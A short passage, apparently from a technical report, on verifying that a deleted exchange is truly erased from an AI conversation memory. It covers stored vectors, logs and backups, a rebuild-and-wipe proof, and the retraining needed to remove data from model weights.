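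Ramesh did not test whether the data had physically left the machine. The version in the timing test kept the deleted vectors in storage and only skipped them when answering. Transcripts, logs and backups needed separate treatment. To let a verifier confirm the deletion, an operator could rebuild the conversation's memory on a second machine without the deleted exchange, then have the first machine wiped under a timed proof. Rebuilding a conversation's memory would add less than a second of computing to the wipe, but removing information from a model's weights this way would require training the model again.
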